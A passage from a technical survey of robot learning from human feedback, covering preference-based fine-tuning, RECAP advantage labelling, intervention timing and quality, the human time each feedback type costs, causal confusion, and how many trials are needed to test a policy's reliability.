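A preference loss can also use complete demonstrations of a behaviour the original policy doesn't have. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught two robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three different styles. In each test, the reference policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of one style. The preferred examples were 60 demonstrations of a second style, some collected through takeovers, and the rejected examples were 60 demonstrations of a third.

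Plain imitation of the preferred style averaged 0.56, where 1 means a complete, correct fold. KTO scored 0.66, and a new method called RKO scored 0.69. RKO gives more weight to preferred and rejected examples that look alike, so training concentrates on the moments where the two styles are easiest to confuse.

RKO beat plain imitation on all nine combinations of garment and style, but each score is an average of only ten runs, and the results varied widely. In a separate analysis of two tasks with different amounts of data, Moletta and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that RKO was better for trousers and a 70.1% probability that it was better for sleeves. The preference methods also had a data advantage. They started from a policy that had learned to fold the same garment, whereas the imitation baseline started from a policy for a different folding task, and they also trained on the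 rejected demonstrations.

### RECAP: judging every action by progress

RECAP replaces the fixed window before a takeover with a learned estimate of progress. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) developed it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and used it to train the VLA their paper, *π*0.6*, is named after, a successor to π0.5. The training data combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

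Training starts with a value function, a separate network that predicts from camera images how long the robot still needs. A person only has to label each run as a success or a failure. Every step then gets a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. For a successful run, the value V is therefore the negative of the number of steps remaining. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of values, and V is the average of that distribution.

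The second step estimates the advantage of each action, which measures whether the next N steps went better or worse than expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t).

Suppose the shirt robot appears to need 600 more steps. If it appears to need 500 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because it has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it instead drops the hanger during those 50 steps and then appears to need 700, the advantage is −150. In principle, the value function can be used to trace a failure to a poor grip even if the operator reacts much later, provided its estimate of the remaining steps reflects the poor grip.

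In the third step, RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always receive the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if the experts' corrections are always good. It also prevents negative labels on the experts' recoveries, since a value function could easily score pulling a hanger back out of the collar as lost progress.

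The fourth step is ordinary imitation with the label as an extra input. The policy trains on both good and bad actions and learns which actions go with each label. When the robot runs, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". The developer can then collect more runs and repeat the procedure, starting each time from the original pretrained model to avoid drift.

A simplified example shows why the corrections matter. Suppose the robot drops 100 hangers. An operator steps in to retrieve 20 of them, and the arm carries on to the collar in the other 80 cases. If the value function wrongly labels 5 of those 80 as positive, the positive examples are 20 retrievals and 5 mistakes. A policy that matches them will retrieve the hanger 80% of the time, while one that imitates all the data without labels will retrieve it 20% of the time. If the operator never steps in, there are no retrievals to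 label, and a policy that imitates the positive examples will still go to the collar.

RECAP can also use classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the difference between positive and ordinary behaviour. PrefPI uses this guidance to produce behaviour the policy has not shown before. Amin and colleagues mostly avoided strong guidance because it can push actions to the extremes of the learned distribution and make the robot move aggressively.

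### What RECAP achieved with and without corrections

The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rates. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

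These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the final policies usually also trained on the robot's own practice. In the box task, each round included 600 runs without human help and 360 with interventions. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second.

Two experiments used no corrections. In one, on T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 runs each raised completions per hour by 50%, and success exceeded 90% after the first round. In the other, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the original policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97% of the time.

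This result shows that a developer can remove a failure without demonstrating the right behaviour again. But the original policy, though it often failed, already produced some correct folds. The value function could label these as positive, and training could make them more common. The collar problem is therefore more like the jumppad agent's left-hand target than the case of a robot that never picks up a dropped hanger.

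Amin and colleagues think human corrections are useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and helping the robot find solutions it would not discover by itself. A takeover disrupts the run, even experts correct inconsistently, and occasional takeovers cannot improve a robot's overall speed. They consider the robot's own practice better suited to these finer improvements. Their system explores in a simple way, finding new behaviour only through chance variation in the policy and human interventions.

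### RECAP's successors in 2026

Researchers have kept RECAP's rule of labelling every human correction as positive while changing other parts of the method. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses RECAP as a baseline, with a separate value function for each task. It labels the robot's actions as positive if they rank in the top 30% by advantage, but labels every human correction as positive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a VLA for desktop tasks, also labels all human-controlled motions as positive. It trains the value function on successful and failed runs, but trains the policy only on successful ones. *WCM* (2026) pairs RECAP with a different value model to train π0.5 on a real arm.

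These changes all still assume that people correct well. If an operator fumbles for two seconds before retrieving the hanger, the fumbling gets a positive label too. *Q-OIL* found that many corrections were no better than the robot's own actions, which suggests that such labels could matter with less skilled operators.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately creates slips and displaced objects and then records corrections, whereas RECAP collects whatever failures occur while the policy runs. The paper compares its method with RECAP's labelling method on a fixed amount of recovery data and concludes that neither dominates the other. Staged failures covered severe mistakes more densely, while RECAP's data contained more ordinary operation.

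In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced RL tokens for the parts of a task that need the most precision. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning receives a compact summary from the VLA, so the large model needs no retraining. The small policy learns from minutes or hours of practice, and it made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster. Because the goal is to do a known task faster, this method addresses the weakness that Amin and colleagues saw in corrections.

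### Who supplies the better example

PrefPI and TakeAD both train on preferences, but a PrefPI user chooses the best of the robot's own attempts, while a TakeAD expert supplies an action that the policy may never have produced. HAPO, PHIL and the folding study also get preferred examples from people. For adding a missing behaviour, whether the preferred example comes from a person or the robot matters more than whether the developer uses cloning, DPO or advantage labels.

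In the folding study, DPO scored an average of 0.55 over all nine combinations, almost exactly the same as plain imitation. Both methods could learn a style the reference policy had not been taught, because both trained on the same 60 demonstrations of it. If a person had only ranked the reference policy's folds, DPO would have had no examples of the new style unless the policy happened to produce them.

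RECAP can learn from the robot's own practice, which produced the correct collar folds, or from an operator, who could show it how to retrieve a hanger. The policy learns from both in the same way, so being a form of reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether RECAP can add a behaviour.

The choice of method still affects how well the robot performs with the examples it has. Amin and colleagues trained two other reinforcement learning methods on the data they had collected with RECAP for folding T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower robot. A version of the widely used PPO algorithm needed such small updates to remain stable that it performed poorly. RECAP completed far more folds per hour than either.

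## How much human time does each kind of feedback take?

In Tang and Zhi's experiments, operators spent about two minutes per task at the controls correcting the robot. The total human time was higher, because someone who knew how to operate the arms had to be available while the policy ran and put the objects back after each run. Preference feedback also takes longer than the second needed to choose between two clips, because the robot has to perform both motions and the person has to watch them.

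### Where the time goes

Suppose the shirt-hanging robot's runs last a minute, someone needs 20 seconds to put the shirt and hanger back, and every other run needs a ten-second takeover. Collecting 100 takeovers then requires 200 runs and about 4.4 hours, but the operator controls the robot for only 17 minutes. The human time reported in a paper could therefore differ by a factor of 16, depending on whether it covers the whole session or only the takeovers.

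Hoque and colleagues measure burden as the time a person spends on takeovers and switching. This leaves out watching, which takes up most of the time in the example. Their robot-gated method reduces watching, but the person still has to be ready to respond. People giving demonstrations spend almost all their time acting. People giving preferences judge instead of acting, and can do so later and somewhere else, but on a real robot someone still has to reset the scene after every run.

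The time a person spends controlling the robot depends heavily on the equipment. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, asked eight people to demonstrate three tasks on an electronics test board. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took 24 seconds on average when people moved the arm by hand, 65 seconds with a gamepad and 75 seconds with hand gestures. Moving the arm by hand also gave the most reliable recordings on the two harder tasks. On the easiest task, picking up a peg, replays of the gamepad recordings succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 88% for recordings made by moving the arm by hand. The study only replayed the recordings, so it doesn't show how much human time a learned behaviour would take.

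Failed attempts also take up human time. Participants in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) failed at least five times on average while providing ten successful demonstrations, and many of them complained about the joystick. Hu and colleagues chose ordinary virtual-reality controllers for RaC because 3D mice and smartphones are hard to use for dexterous work and force-feedback exoskeletons require specialised equipment. They also changed the software so that operators could take over instantly, without first lining up the controllers with the robot's grippers. But *Q-OIL* found that even experienced operators don't always give good corrections.

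### Why budgets are hard to compare

An hour of data may mean an hour of recorded motion or an hour of someone's working day. An hour of recording contains 216,000 frames on RaC's robot, which runs at 60 frames per second, but 36,000 in the jumppad study, where the agent received ten images per second. The extra frames add little, since neighbouring ones are almost identical. Trajectories vary even more in how much human time they contain, and each run with interventions that Amin and colleagues count may include a few seconds of human control or several minutes.

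The number of comparisons can overstate the human time needed. Jelley and colleagues formed every possible pair from the rollouts they selected, so 15 clips yield 105 comparisons. They estimate that a person would need less than an hour to label about 100 comparisons for their task, but someone who put 15 short clips in order might need only a few minutes.

PrefPI's users instead select the best rollouts from a batch. Picking 20 out of 50 conveys at most log₂ C(50, 20), or about 45 bits, which is less than one bit per rollout. If each rollout lasts about 20 seconds, watching all 150 from the experiment on lifting height takes 50 minutes.

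The table lists how much human time six systems used. Their tasks range from crossing part of a game map to hanging a shirt, and their starting policies differ, so the table can't show which method needs the least human time.

| System and task | Data before the feedback | Human feedback added | Other running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumppad agent: reach a chosen pad | 9,875 hours of play, including 300 selected recordings | About 100 comparisons, simulated by a rule | 9,600 practice episodes, about a day |
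| PrefPI: lift a cube higher | Pretrained VLA and 100 demonstrations | Selections from 150 rollouts | The 150 rollouts themselves |
| ThriftyDAgger: thread a simulated ring over a peg | 30 demonstrations | 84 takeovers with 4,153 actions | About 5,850 policy actions |
| AutoIntervene: seven two-armed tasks | 30 demonstrations per task, about 16 minutes | 123 seconds of control per task | At least ten runs per task |
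| RaC: hang a shirt | Full demonstrations | Recoveries and corrections, with 5 hours of data in total | Policy runs before each takeover |
| RECAP: assemble a box | Pretrained VLA and demonstrations | 360 runs with interventions per round | 600 unaided runs per round |

Every system, including the two that learned from preferences, started from recordings of people doing the task. For those two, the time people spent giving preferences is therefore the time needed to change a working policy, not to create one.

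### A break-even calculation

Waiting for a behaviour to appear is quicker than demonstrating it if the behaviour appears often enough. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to watch a rollout, and the behaviour appears in a fraction p of rollouts. On average they have to watch 1/p rollouts to see it once, which takes 30/p seconds. If a demonstration takes 10 minutes, including setup and failed attempts, waiting is quicker only when 30/p is less than 600, or p is above 5%.

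The expected wait is 2.5 minutes at p = 20%, 50 minutes at 1%, and about 83 hours at one in 10,000. Individual waits vary widely. Even at the break-even point of p = 5%, there is about a 5% chance that the person will still be waiting after 59 rollouts, or nearly half an hour.

For a recovery, p includes the chance that the robot gets into trouble. If the shirt robot drops its hanger in one run out of ten and picks it up after one in ten of those drops, p is 1%. Starting every run with a dropped hanger would raise p to 10% and cut the expected wait from 50 minutes to 5, provided the robot recovers from staged drops as often as from real ones.

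The result depends just as much on how long demonstrating takes. Tang and Zhi collected ten extra demonstrations for each task, which took an average of 47 seconds each. If an operator who is already at the controls needs 45 seconds per demonstration, waiting takes less human time only when p exceeds 67%. If the operator first needs 30 minutes to set up the equipment, the threshold for a single example falls to 1.6%. For 50 examples it is 37%, because the set-up time is spread across all of them. Preferences therefore look best when a developer needs only a few examples and has no operator ready.

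The model leaves out the time needed to reset the scene and assumes that the person watches every run in full. If they could dismiss a failed run after watching three seconds of its recording, the threshold in the original example would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. This would save only human time, because the robot would still need the full 30 seconds for each run.

The calculation also treats p as fixed, although each round of preference training should raise it if the behaviour appears often enough to select. Finally, it counts one sighting of the behaviour as equal to one demonstration, even though the policy's lucky success may be clumsy and a person can choose what to demonstrate and from which starting state.

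### What side-by-side studies found

The clearest evidence that giving preferences is easier on people concerns physical effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared two groups of 12 people using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. One group chose between simulated clips of a robot arm carrying a mug. The other group, from the earlier study *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand.

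Merker and colleagues compared the workload of people who gave preferences by choosing between clips with that of people who guided the robot by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for hand guidance. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference could be due to chance. They found no clear difference in the rest of the workload, which averaged 20.1 and 22.7 without physical demand. Both groups also received explanations of what the robot was unsure about. These explanations reduced workload in the preference study, so choosing between clips without them would probably be more demanding. The comparison did not cover how long people spent or how much the robot learned.

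Remote control may remove much of this physical advantage. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, the gamepad had the lowest physical demand of the three methods, at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but its mental demand was 3.9, compared with 1.7 for moving the arm by hand. A study directly comparing preference feedback with gamepad control would therefore need to focus on mental effort.

Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrations against labels that people added to recordings of the robot, using the same number of runs for each. Demonstrations produced better policies, and their advantage would probably have been larger if the comparison had matched human time instead. People watched the recordings at half speed, so labelling a run took at least twice as long as the run itself, and the robot had to perform it first. The experiment took each person about two hours.

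Tang and Zhi's results allow a rough comparison of improvement per minute. Ten extra demonstrations took 7.8 minutes of human control and raised average success by 25.1 percentage points, or about 3 points per minute. AutoIntervene's corrections took 2 minutes of control and raised it by 49.1 points, or about 24 points per minute. However, those corrections came from ten successful runs per task. If each run lasted 40 seconds and the operator had to be present throughout, the corrections took at least 6.7 minutes of the operator's time, which gives at most 7 points per minute. Corrections would still improve success faster than demonstrations, but by a factor of about two instead of eight, and time spent on failed runs would reduce the advantage further.

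A robot could also choose the type of feedback itself, weighing what it expects to learn against the effort required of the person. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated teachers. Its algorithm could ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a yes-or-no judgement. When all four were assigned the same effort, it usually asked for one demonstration first and then mostly for preferences. When demonstrations were assigned an effort of 20, corrections 15, preferences 10 and yes-or-no judgements 5, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements.

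Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned these effort values themselves as an example, so the results don't show what people find tiring. The algorithm divides the expected information by the logarithm of the effort value. A demonstration has four times the effort value of a yes-or-no question, but the algorithm will choose it if it is expected to give more than 1.9 times as much information.

"Information" here means only what the robot learns about how much the teacher cares about each feature of a motion, such as its distance from a person. The robot already knows which features might matter. Merker and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their robot doesn't need a person to show it how to move a mug, but a robot that has never picked up a fallen hanger may need a demonstration. These studies therefore probably understate the value of demonstrations for adding a new motion.

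### What untrained people can teach

Most of the operators described so far had some experience with robots. For *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people to teach a car to drive in a racing game, and 29 of them had little or no experience developing AI. After about four minutes of practice with a gamepad, the participants could record as many demonstrations as they liked, test the resulting policy and decide when to stop.

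Half the participants gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The other half could also write instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned the instructions into a small program that determined which features the policy considered and how they affected the controls. Training then fitted the program's numerical weights to the demonstrations.

Both groups reached similar average speeds on the training track from a normal start, 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. The instructions helped more when conditions changed. Policies trained with them were 8.1 points faster on unseen tracks, 8.5 points faster from unusual starting positions and 11.0 points faster when the researchers added noise to the car's controls.

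People who gave instructions also needed 44% less demonstration data, an average of 5,455 data points instead of 9,699. If each data point is one step of the game, which runs at 25 steps per second, that is about 3.6 minutes of driving instead of 6.5. Yet their sessions averaged 35.9 minutes, compared with 28.5 for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Needing less data did not shorten their sessions, probably because participants spent most of each session on other activities, such as testing the policy.

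The participants also found ways around their limited driving skill. Some couldn't reliably finish the track, so they demonstrated it in separate sections. They could also place the car at an awkward angle and show how to recover, which is a simple way to stage a failure. Judging the result was harder, as the two groups expected their policies to do about equally well on unseen tracks, although the policies trained with instructions did better there.

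These results come from a game in which the policy received the car's speed and the shape of the road as numbers. A robot with only camera images would first need a way to extract such features. Zhu and colleagues showed that untrained people can give useful demonstrations, but they didn't test preferences or takeovers, so their study doesn't show whether ranking would have been quicker.

### Skill at judging and skill at doing

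Preferences are most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it. Zhu and colleagues point out that their system can't follow an instruction to go faster than the demonstrations, because it takes its driving speed from them. But PrefPI's users got a robot arm to complete its task in little more than half the original time just by selecting the fastest runs. Preferences also suit people who can't reach the robot or lack the strength or dexterity to guide it.

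Safe remote judging may require a good simulator, however, which someone has to build. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated clips because carrying out arbitrary motions on a real robot would be unsafe without a filter. A filter would hide the bad behaviour, and they cite work showing that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour people would reject.

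The main argument for demonstrations is that each one specifies a complete motion, while a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information.

This difference also affects which feedback to collect first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes demonstrations as providing coarse, high-level information and preferences as refining the details. It proves that, when a robot chooses preference questions for the information they provide, asking them after the demonstrations yields at least as much information about the person's goals as asking them before.

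People can also make each takeover more useful by explaining it. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), people add notes to a few interventions, and the system turns the notes into spatial conditions that it can apply in new situations. It then chooses among motions proposed by a frozen VLA. This method succeeded more often than a version of HG-DAgger, with fewer interventions, but it can't guarantee a recovery if none of the proposed motions would work.

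## How widely and how reliably does the added behaviour work?

A person can correct a failure only if they see it happen and recognise it as a failure. Suppose the shirt-hanging robot catches its hanger in a sleeve once in every 500 runs. An operator who watches 100 runs has only an 18% chance of seeing this happen, so the policy will probably go into use without any correction for it.

### Failures that nobody corrects

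Each run also yields fewer corrections as the policy improves. Ai and colleagues found that over four rounds on eight tasks, takeovers per run fell by 63% on average and time under human control fell by 72%. The remaining takeovers clustered around a few hard moments, such as lifting a basket by both handles or placing a second, smaller piece of bread.

Some failures leave no visible sign. If the robot hangs a shirt but pulls off a button, the operator may count the run as a success. A method such as RaC, which adds runs that succeed without human help to the training data, would then train the policy to repeat the damage.

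Operators also miss failures they could have seen. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, people supervising a simulated car sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers partly compensated by recording extra runs without a supervisor and labelling every crash automatically. On a four-lane highway, this cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 50% to 34%. The approach only works for failures that a program can detect.

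### Reusable rules instead of stored actions

A corrected failure may return when the scene changes, because fine-tuning ties each corrective action to the images in the recording. *OopsieRecover* tries to capture the reason for the correction instead. Suppose a mug hits a coffee machine on its way to the tray. The operator takes over, steers the mug around the machine and adds a short note. A vision-language model receives the note, the instruction and the tracked positions of the relevant objects, and writes a small program with two parts: a condition for when it applies, such as the mug being near the tray, and a penalty for what to avoid, such as too little clearance.

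The system then checks the rule against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and the rule must trigger before the person stepped in. If either check fails, the model revises the program. Whenever the rule triggers in later runs, the system samples several motions from the frozen VLA, predicts how each would move the objects and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

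The researchers compared the rules with fine-tuning π0.5 on the same five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Fine-tuning improved success by 40% when runs began from the states in which people had given the corrections. That improvement did not carry over to new object positions or unseen scenes, but the rules worked in both. On the coffee-mug task with new object positions, the rules reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many. On three real tasks, average progress was 61.0% with the rules and 35.1% with the next-best method.

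The comparison is probably biased towards the rules. In simulation, the system predicted the result of each motion with the simulator's physics, which a real robot doesn't have. The fine-tuned policy also seems to have been trained on the corrections alone, which Karli and Fitzgerald found can badly damage a policy. Although the stated aim includes transfer to related tasks, the reported results cover only new positions and scenes. The rules are also better suited to avoiding collisions than to adding a grasp that the VLA never proposes.

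Corrections can also go into a model's prompt. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) controlled simulated robots with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they could not fine-tune. Each time an operator took over, the next prompt included the robot's positions at the start and end of the takeover. Two or three takeovers often largely eliminated a type of failure. In test scenes where nobody had intervened, success at putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%, and at attaching a camera to a tripod from 0% to 50%. The method can't teach fine movements that need continuous adjustment, because the model outputs only occasional target positions.

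### Late, hesitant and mistaken corrections

Late takeovers reduce the value of the data even when the corrections are good. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested this with a simulated humanoid and a trained policy as the operator. HG-DAgger trained on three equal-sized sets of corrections with different average delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

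A developer can partly compensate for late takeovers by asking supervisors how late each one was. In the highway experiment, supervisors rated each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash they could no longer prevent. The researchers used these ratings to rank stretches of driving, fitted a cost function to the rankings, and trained the policy to imitate the supervisor while keeping the cost low. This policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL, which treats the robot's actions well before a takeover as good enough.

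Taking over too early wastes effort. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a program act as the expert and take over at six fixed times in a simulated drawer task, then retrained each policy on the same number of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. With an immediate takeover, much of the data covers movements the policy already performs well.

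Zhao and colleagues compared takeovers triggered by failure with full demonstrations, again using equal numbers of expert actions. The takeovers led to lower success in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and policy tested. This conflicts with the large gains that Ai and colleagues got from corrections timed by humans, but their operators could step in before a failure was complete.

The best time to take over therefore seems to be shortly before the part of the task that the policy can't do. TimelyDAgger tries to find this point by adjusting how readily the robot requests help. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the robot requests help earlier next time. If the policy would have done much the same as the expert, the robot requests help later. TimelyDAgger had the highest success in 13 of the 15 combinations. To add a recovery, however, a developer still needs some takeovers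 that begin after the failure.

Corrections can be poor even when they are well timed. *Q-OIL* compared the actions of its eight participants with those of a trained reference policy. Measured by the expected time to finish the task, actions during takeovers were 3.16 times as slow as the best action, while actions in demonstrations were 1.91 times as slow. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. Some of these may have been cautious retreats that were unnecessary by the reference policy's standard. A person's strategy can also differ from the policy's, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, so a correction may conflict with what the policy has already learned.

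The same study varied the quality of simulated corrections. HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrector always succeeded, but Q-OIL did best with weaker correctors. Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken under human control, so that it explores near the corrections without having to copy them. On its own, the bonus may also teach the robot to value the situations that prompt a human to take over, because reinforcement learning assigns value to states that lead to a reward. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a separate value estimate that ignores the bonus. In tests without the separate estimate, success fell as the bonus grew.

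Hesitation is a bigger problem with humanoid robots, because the operator has to match the robot's whole posture before taking over and can't feel what its hands touch. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back at first. When HG-DAgger imitated these takeovers, the robot often hesitated too, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. ROVE instead scores actions by the progress that follows them and penalises the end of the operator's adjustment period. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

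Operators may need less skill on simpler robots. Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience each correct a single-armed robot as it hung mugs. The cumulative share of time under human control fell for all three, in one case from 34.6% to 19.9%, but three people and one task are too few to show how much skill matters.

### Missing information and wrong cues

No number of corrections can teach a policy to respond to something it can't observe. If a driver brakes because they see a pedestrian's feet beneath a parked van, but the car's camera shows only the van, the policy may learn to brake for parked vans.

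The same problem arises if the camera records the relevant detail but the base model doesn't extract it. This is why more takeovers could not teach TakeAD's car to respond to the colour of a traffic light. Developers can reduce operators' reliance on details the camera misses by showing them only the robot's own camera images, but operators can still respond to details the model ignores.

Even when the right cue is available, the policy may learn a different one. De Haan and colleagues described this problem, called causal confusion, in 2019. As *GABRIL* (2025) summarises their work, imitation policies can rely on accidental correlations instead of causes, and then generalise poorly. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that stands next to a bowl in every recording. The robot may find the cup by looking at the bowl, which fails once someone moves the bowl.

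Guo and colleagues describe two versions of the problem in which the policy's own past behaviour is the misleading cue. A driving policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. One that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. The first could help explain why TakeAD's car tended to stay still after stopping.

A policy is especially likely to learn the wrong cue from a small set of corrections, because many accidental cues fit so few examples. If all ten corrections for a dropped hanger involve a blue shirt, the policy may reach for the table whenever it sees a blue shirt.

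Guo and colleagues found another misleading cue in residual policies, which add a correction to the base policy's action. The residual network is trained to predict a_human − a_base. If it also receives a_base as an input, it can subtract a_base directly and is left to learn a_human, the person's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that training is then equivalent to behaviour cloning with the same inputs. A small network trained on a few takeovers therefore has to learn the whole action in the situations where the much larger base policy failed.

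In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, π0.5 succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a residual policy that received only the size of π0.5's proposed movement raised the success rate to 95.0%, but adding one that received the full action lowered it to 40.0%. The proof alone doesn't show that removing the full action from the input helps in general. Xu and colleagues found that including it made their residual policy worse at fitting belts but better at flipping books.

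Several methods try to steer policies towards the right cues. *GABRIL* uses recordings of where people look. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has the policy learn which parts of its input should affect its actions, and reports better generalisation than the standard ACT policy. Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant objects also affected VLAs.

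Some skills are too hard for any human operator to demonstrate. The humanoid experiment on delayed takeovers used a trained policy as the expert because people could not control the simulated body. For such skills, ranking may be the only practical form of human feedback.

### How ranking goes wrong

Occasional random mistakes in preference labels weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose a person would normally choose the better clip 95% of the time, but 20% of their answers are accidentally reversed. They then choose the better clip 77% of the time, and the reward gap inferred with the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. Consistent errors are worse because collecting more labels reinforces them, as when a badly threaded hanger looks fine from the camera's angle.

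Published results may understate this problem because, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* points out, most robotics research on preferences uses a programmed reward in place of a person. The study's method turns supervisors' ratings of their delays into rankings, which makes it possible to test the effect of label quality. When the researchers replaced the ratings with rougher estimates, the share of highway runs that ended in a crash or off the road rose from 34% to 58%. With a different baseline that used the same takeover data and about 2,200 direct comparisons between clips, 83% of runs ended the same way.

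A policy can also exploit errors in a reward model, especially for behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. In one version of the highway experiment, the cost function learned only from rankings, and the resulting policy drove faster than any other version and crashed or left the road in 99% of runs. The researchers then also trained the cost function on noisy copies of the supervisor's actions, assigning higher costs to noisier copies. This gave the cost function information about unfamiliar actions and cut the rate of crashes and road departures to 28%.

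The preference loss itself can make the preferred behaviour less likely. DPO's loss improves when the preferred example becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely overall. Suppose each starts with a probability of 20%. If the preferred one falls to 7.4% and the rejected one to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 7.4, so the loss improves. But almost 32 percentage points of probability have moved to other behaviours, which may be worse than either.

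*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that training a language model to refuse unsafe requests can instead shift probability to answers with the opposite meaning. The effect was strongest when the model represented the preferred and rejected answers similarly, and removing the most similar pairs prevented the harm.

Robot corrections often produce similar pairs, because the person's motion may differ from the policy's by only a few centimetres. Likelihood displacement might therefore have contributed to the collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw when they trained on a mixture of early and late corrections, although they did not test this. The advice to remove similar pairs may not carry over to robots, since Moletta and colleagues got good results in garment folding by giving similar examples more weight. A developer can check for displacement by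 measuring whether the policy reproduces the preferred motions more accurately after training, instead of looking only at the gap between preferred and rejected ones. The developer also needs to check that the task still succeeds, since PrefPI's success rate fell when its steering became too aggressive.

### Checking the result

A perfect score in a short test is weak evidence of reliability. If a policy fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n.

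| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ai and colleagues' robot made microwave popcorn in all 25 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. *OopsieRecover* tested a rule about avoiding a steam handle in ten new scenes, and the rule worked every time. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and the test covered only collisions that the researchers set up by steering the arm towards the handle.

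The sample size for testing a recovery is the number of times the robot needed to recover. If the shirt robot drops its hanger in one run out of ten, 60 runs contain about six drops. Even if it retrieves the hanger all six times, its true failure rate after a drop could be as high as 39%. Staging drops provides more trials, but some natural drops are necessary because staged ones may be easier to recover from.

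Comparing two policies takes even more trials. A developer needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% success. Many real-robot comparisons in this field use 10 to 25 trials.

These calculations also assume that trials are independent, which isn't always true. Ai and colleagues ran five sets of 50 trials on a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio. After one round of corrections, average success was 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points between sets. If the trials had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 5.7 points. The 10-point advantage they found for four rounds on this task is therefore less certain than it would be with 250 independent trials per policy.

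The choice of test situations matters as much as their number. If *OopsieRecover* had tested only the original starting states, fine-tuning would have looked successful. A fair test uses situations that played no part in collecting corrections. Guo and colleagues split 260 variants of their simulated tasks into 182 for takeovers and 78 for testing. For the shirt robot, the test set might include new hangers, shirts and table positions, with drops at different stages of the task.

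The developer should also test ordinary runs, in which the robot should not try to recover, and every older task, because retraining can damage skills that the corrections did not cover. Nobody should help the robot during these tests, and the developer should set the number of trials in advance and report all of them. Zhao and colleagues' real-robot results, for example, come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials, and choosing which sequence to report can make a policy look more reliable than it is.
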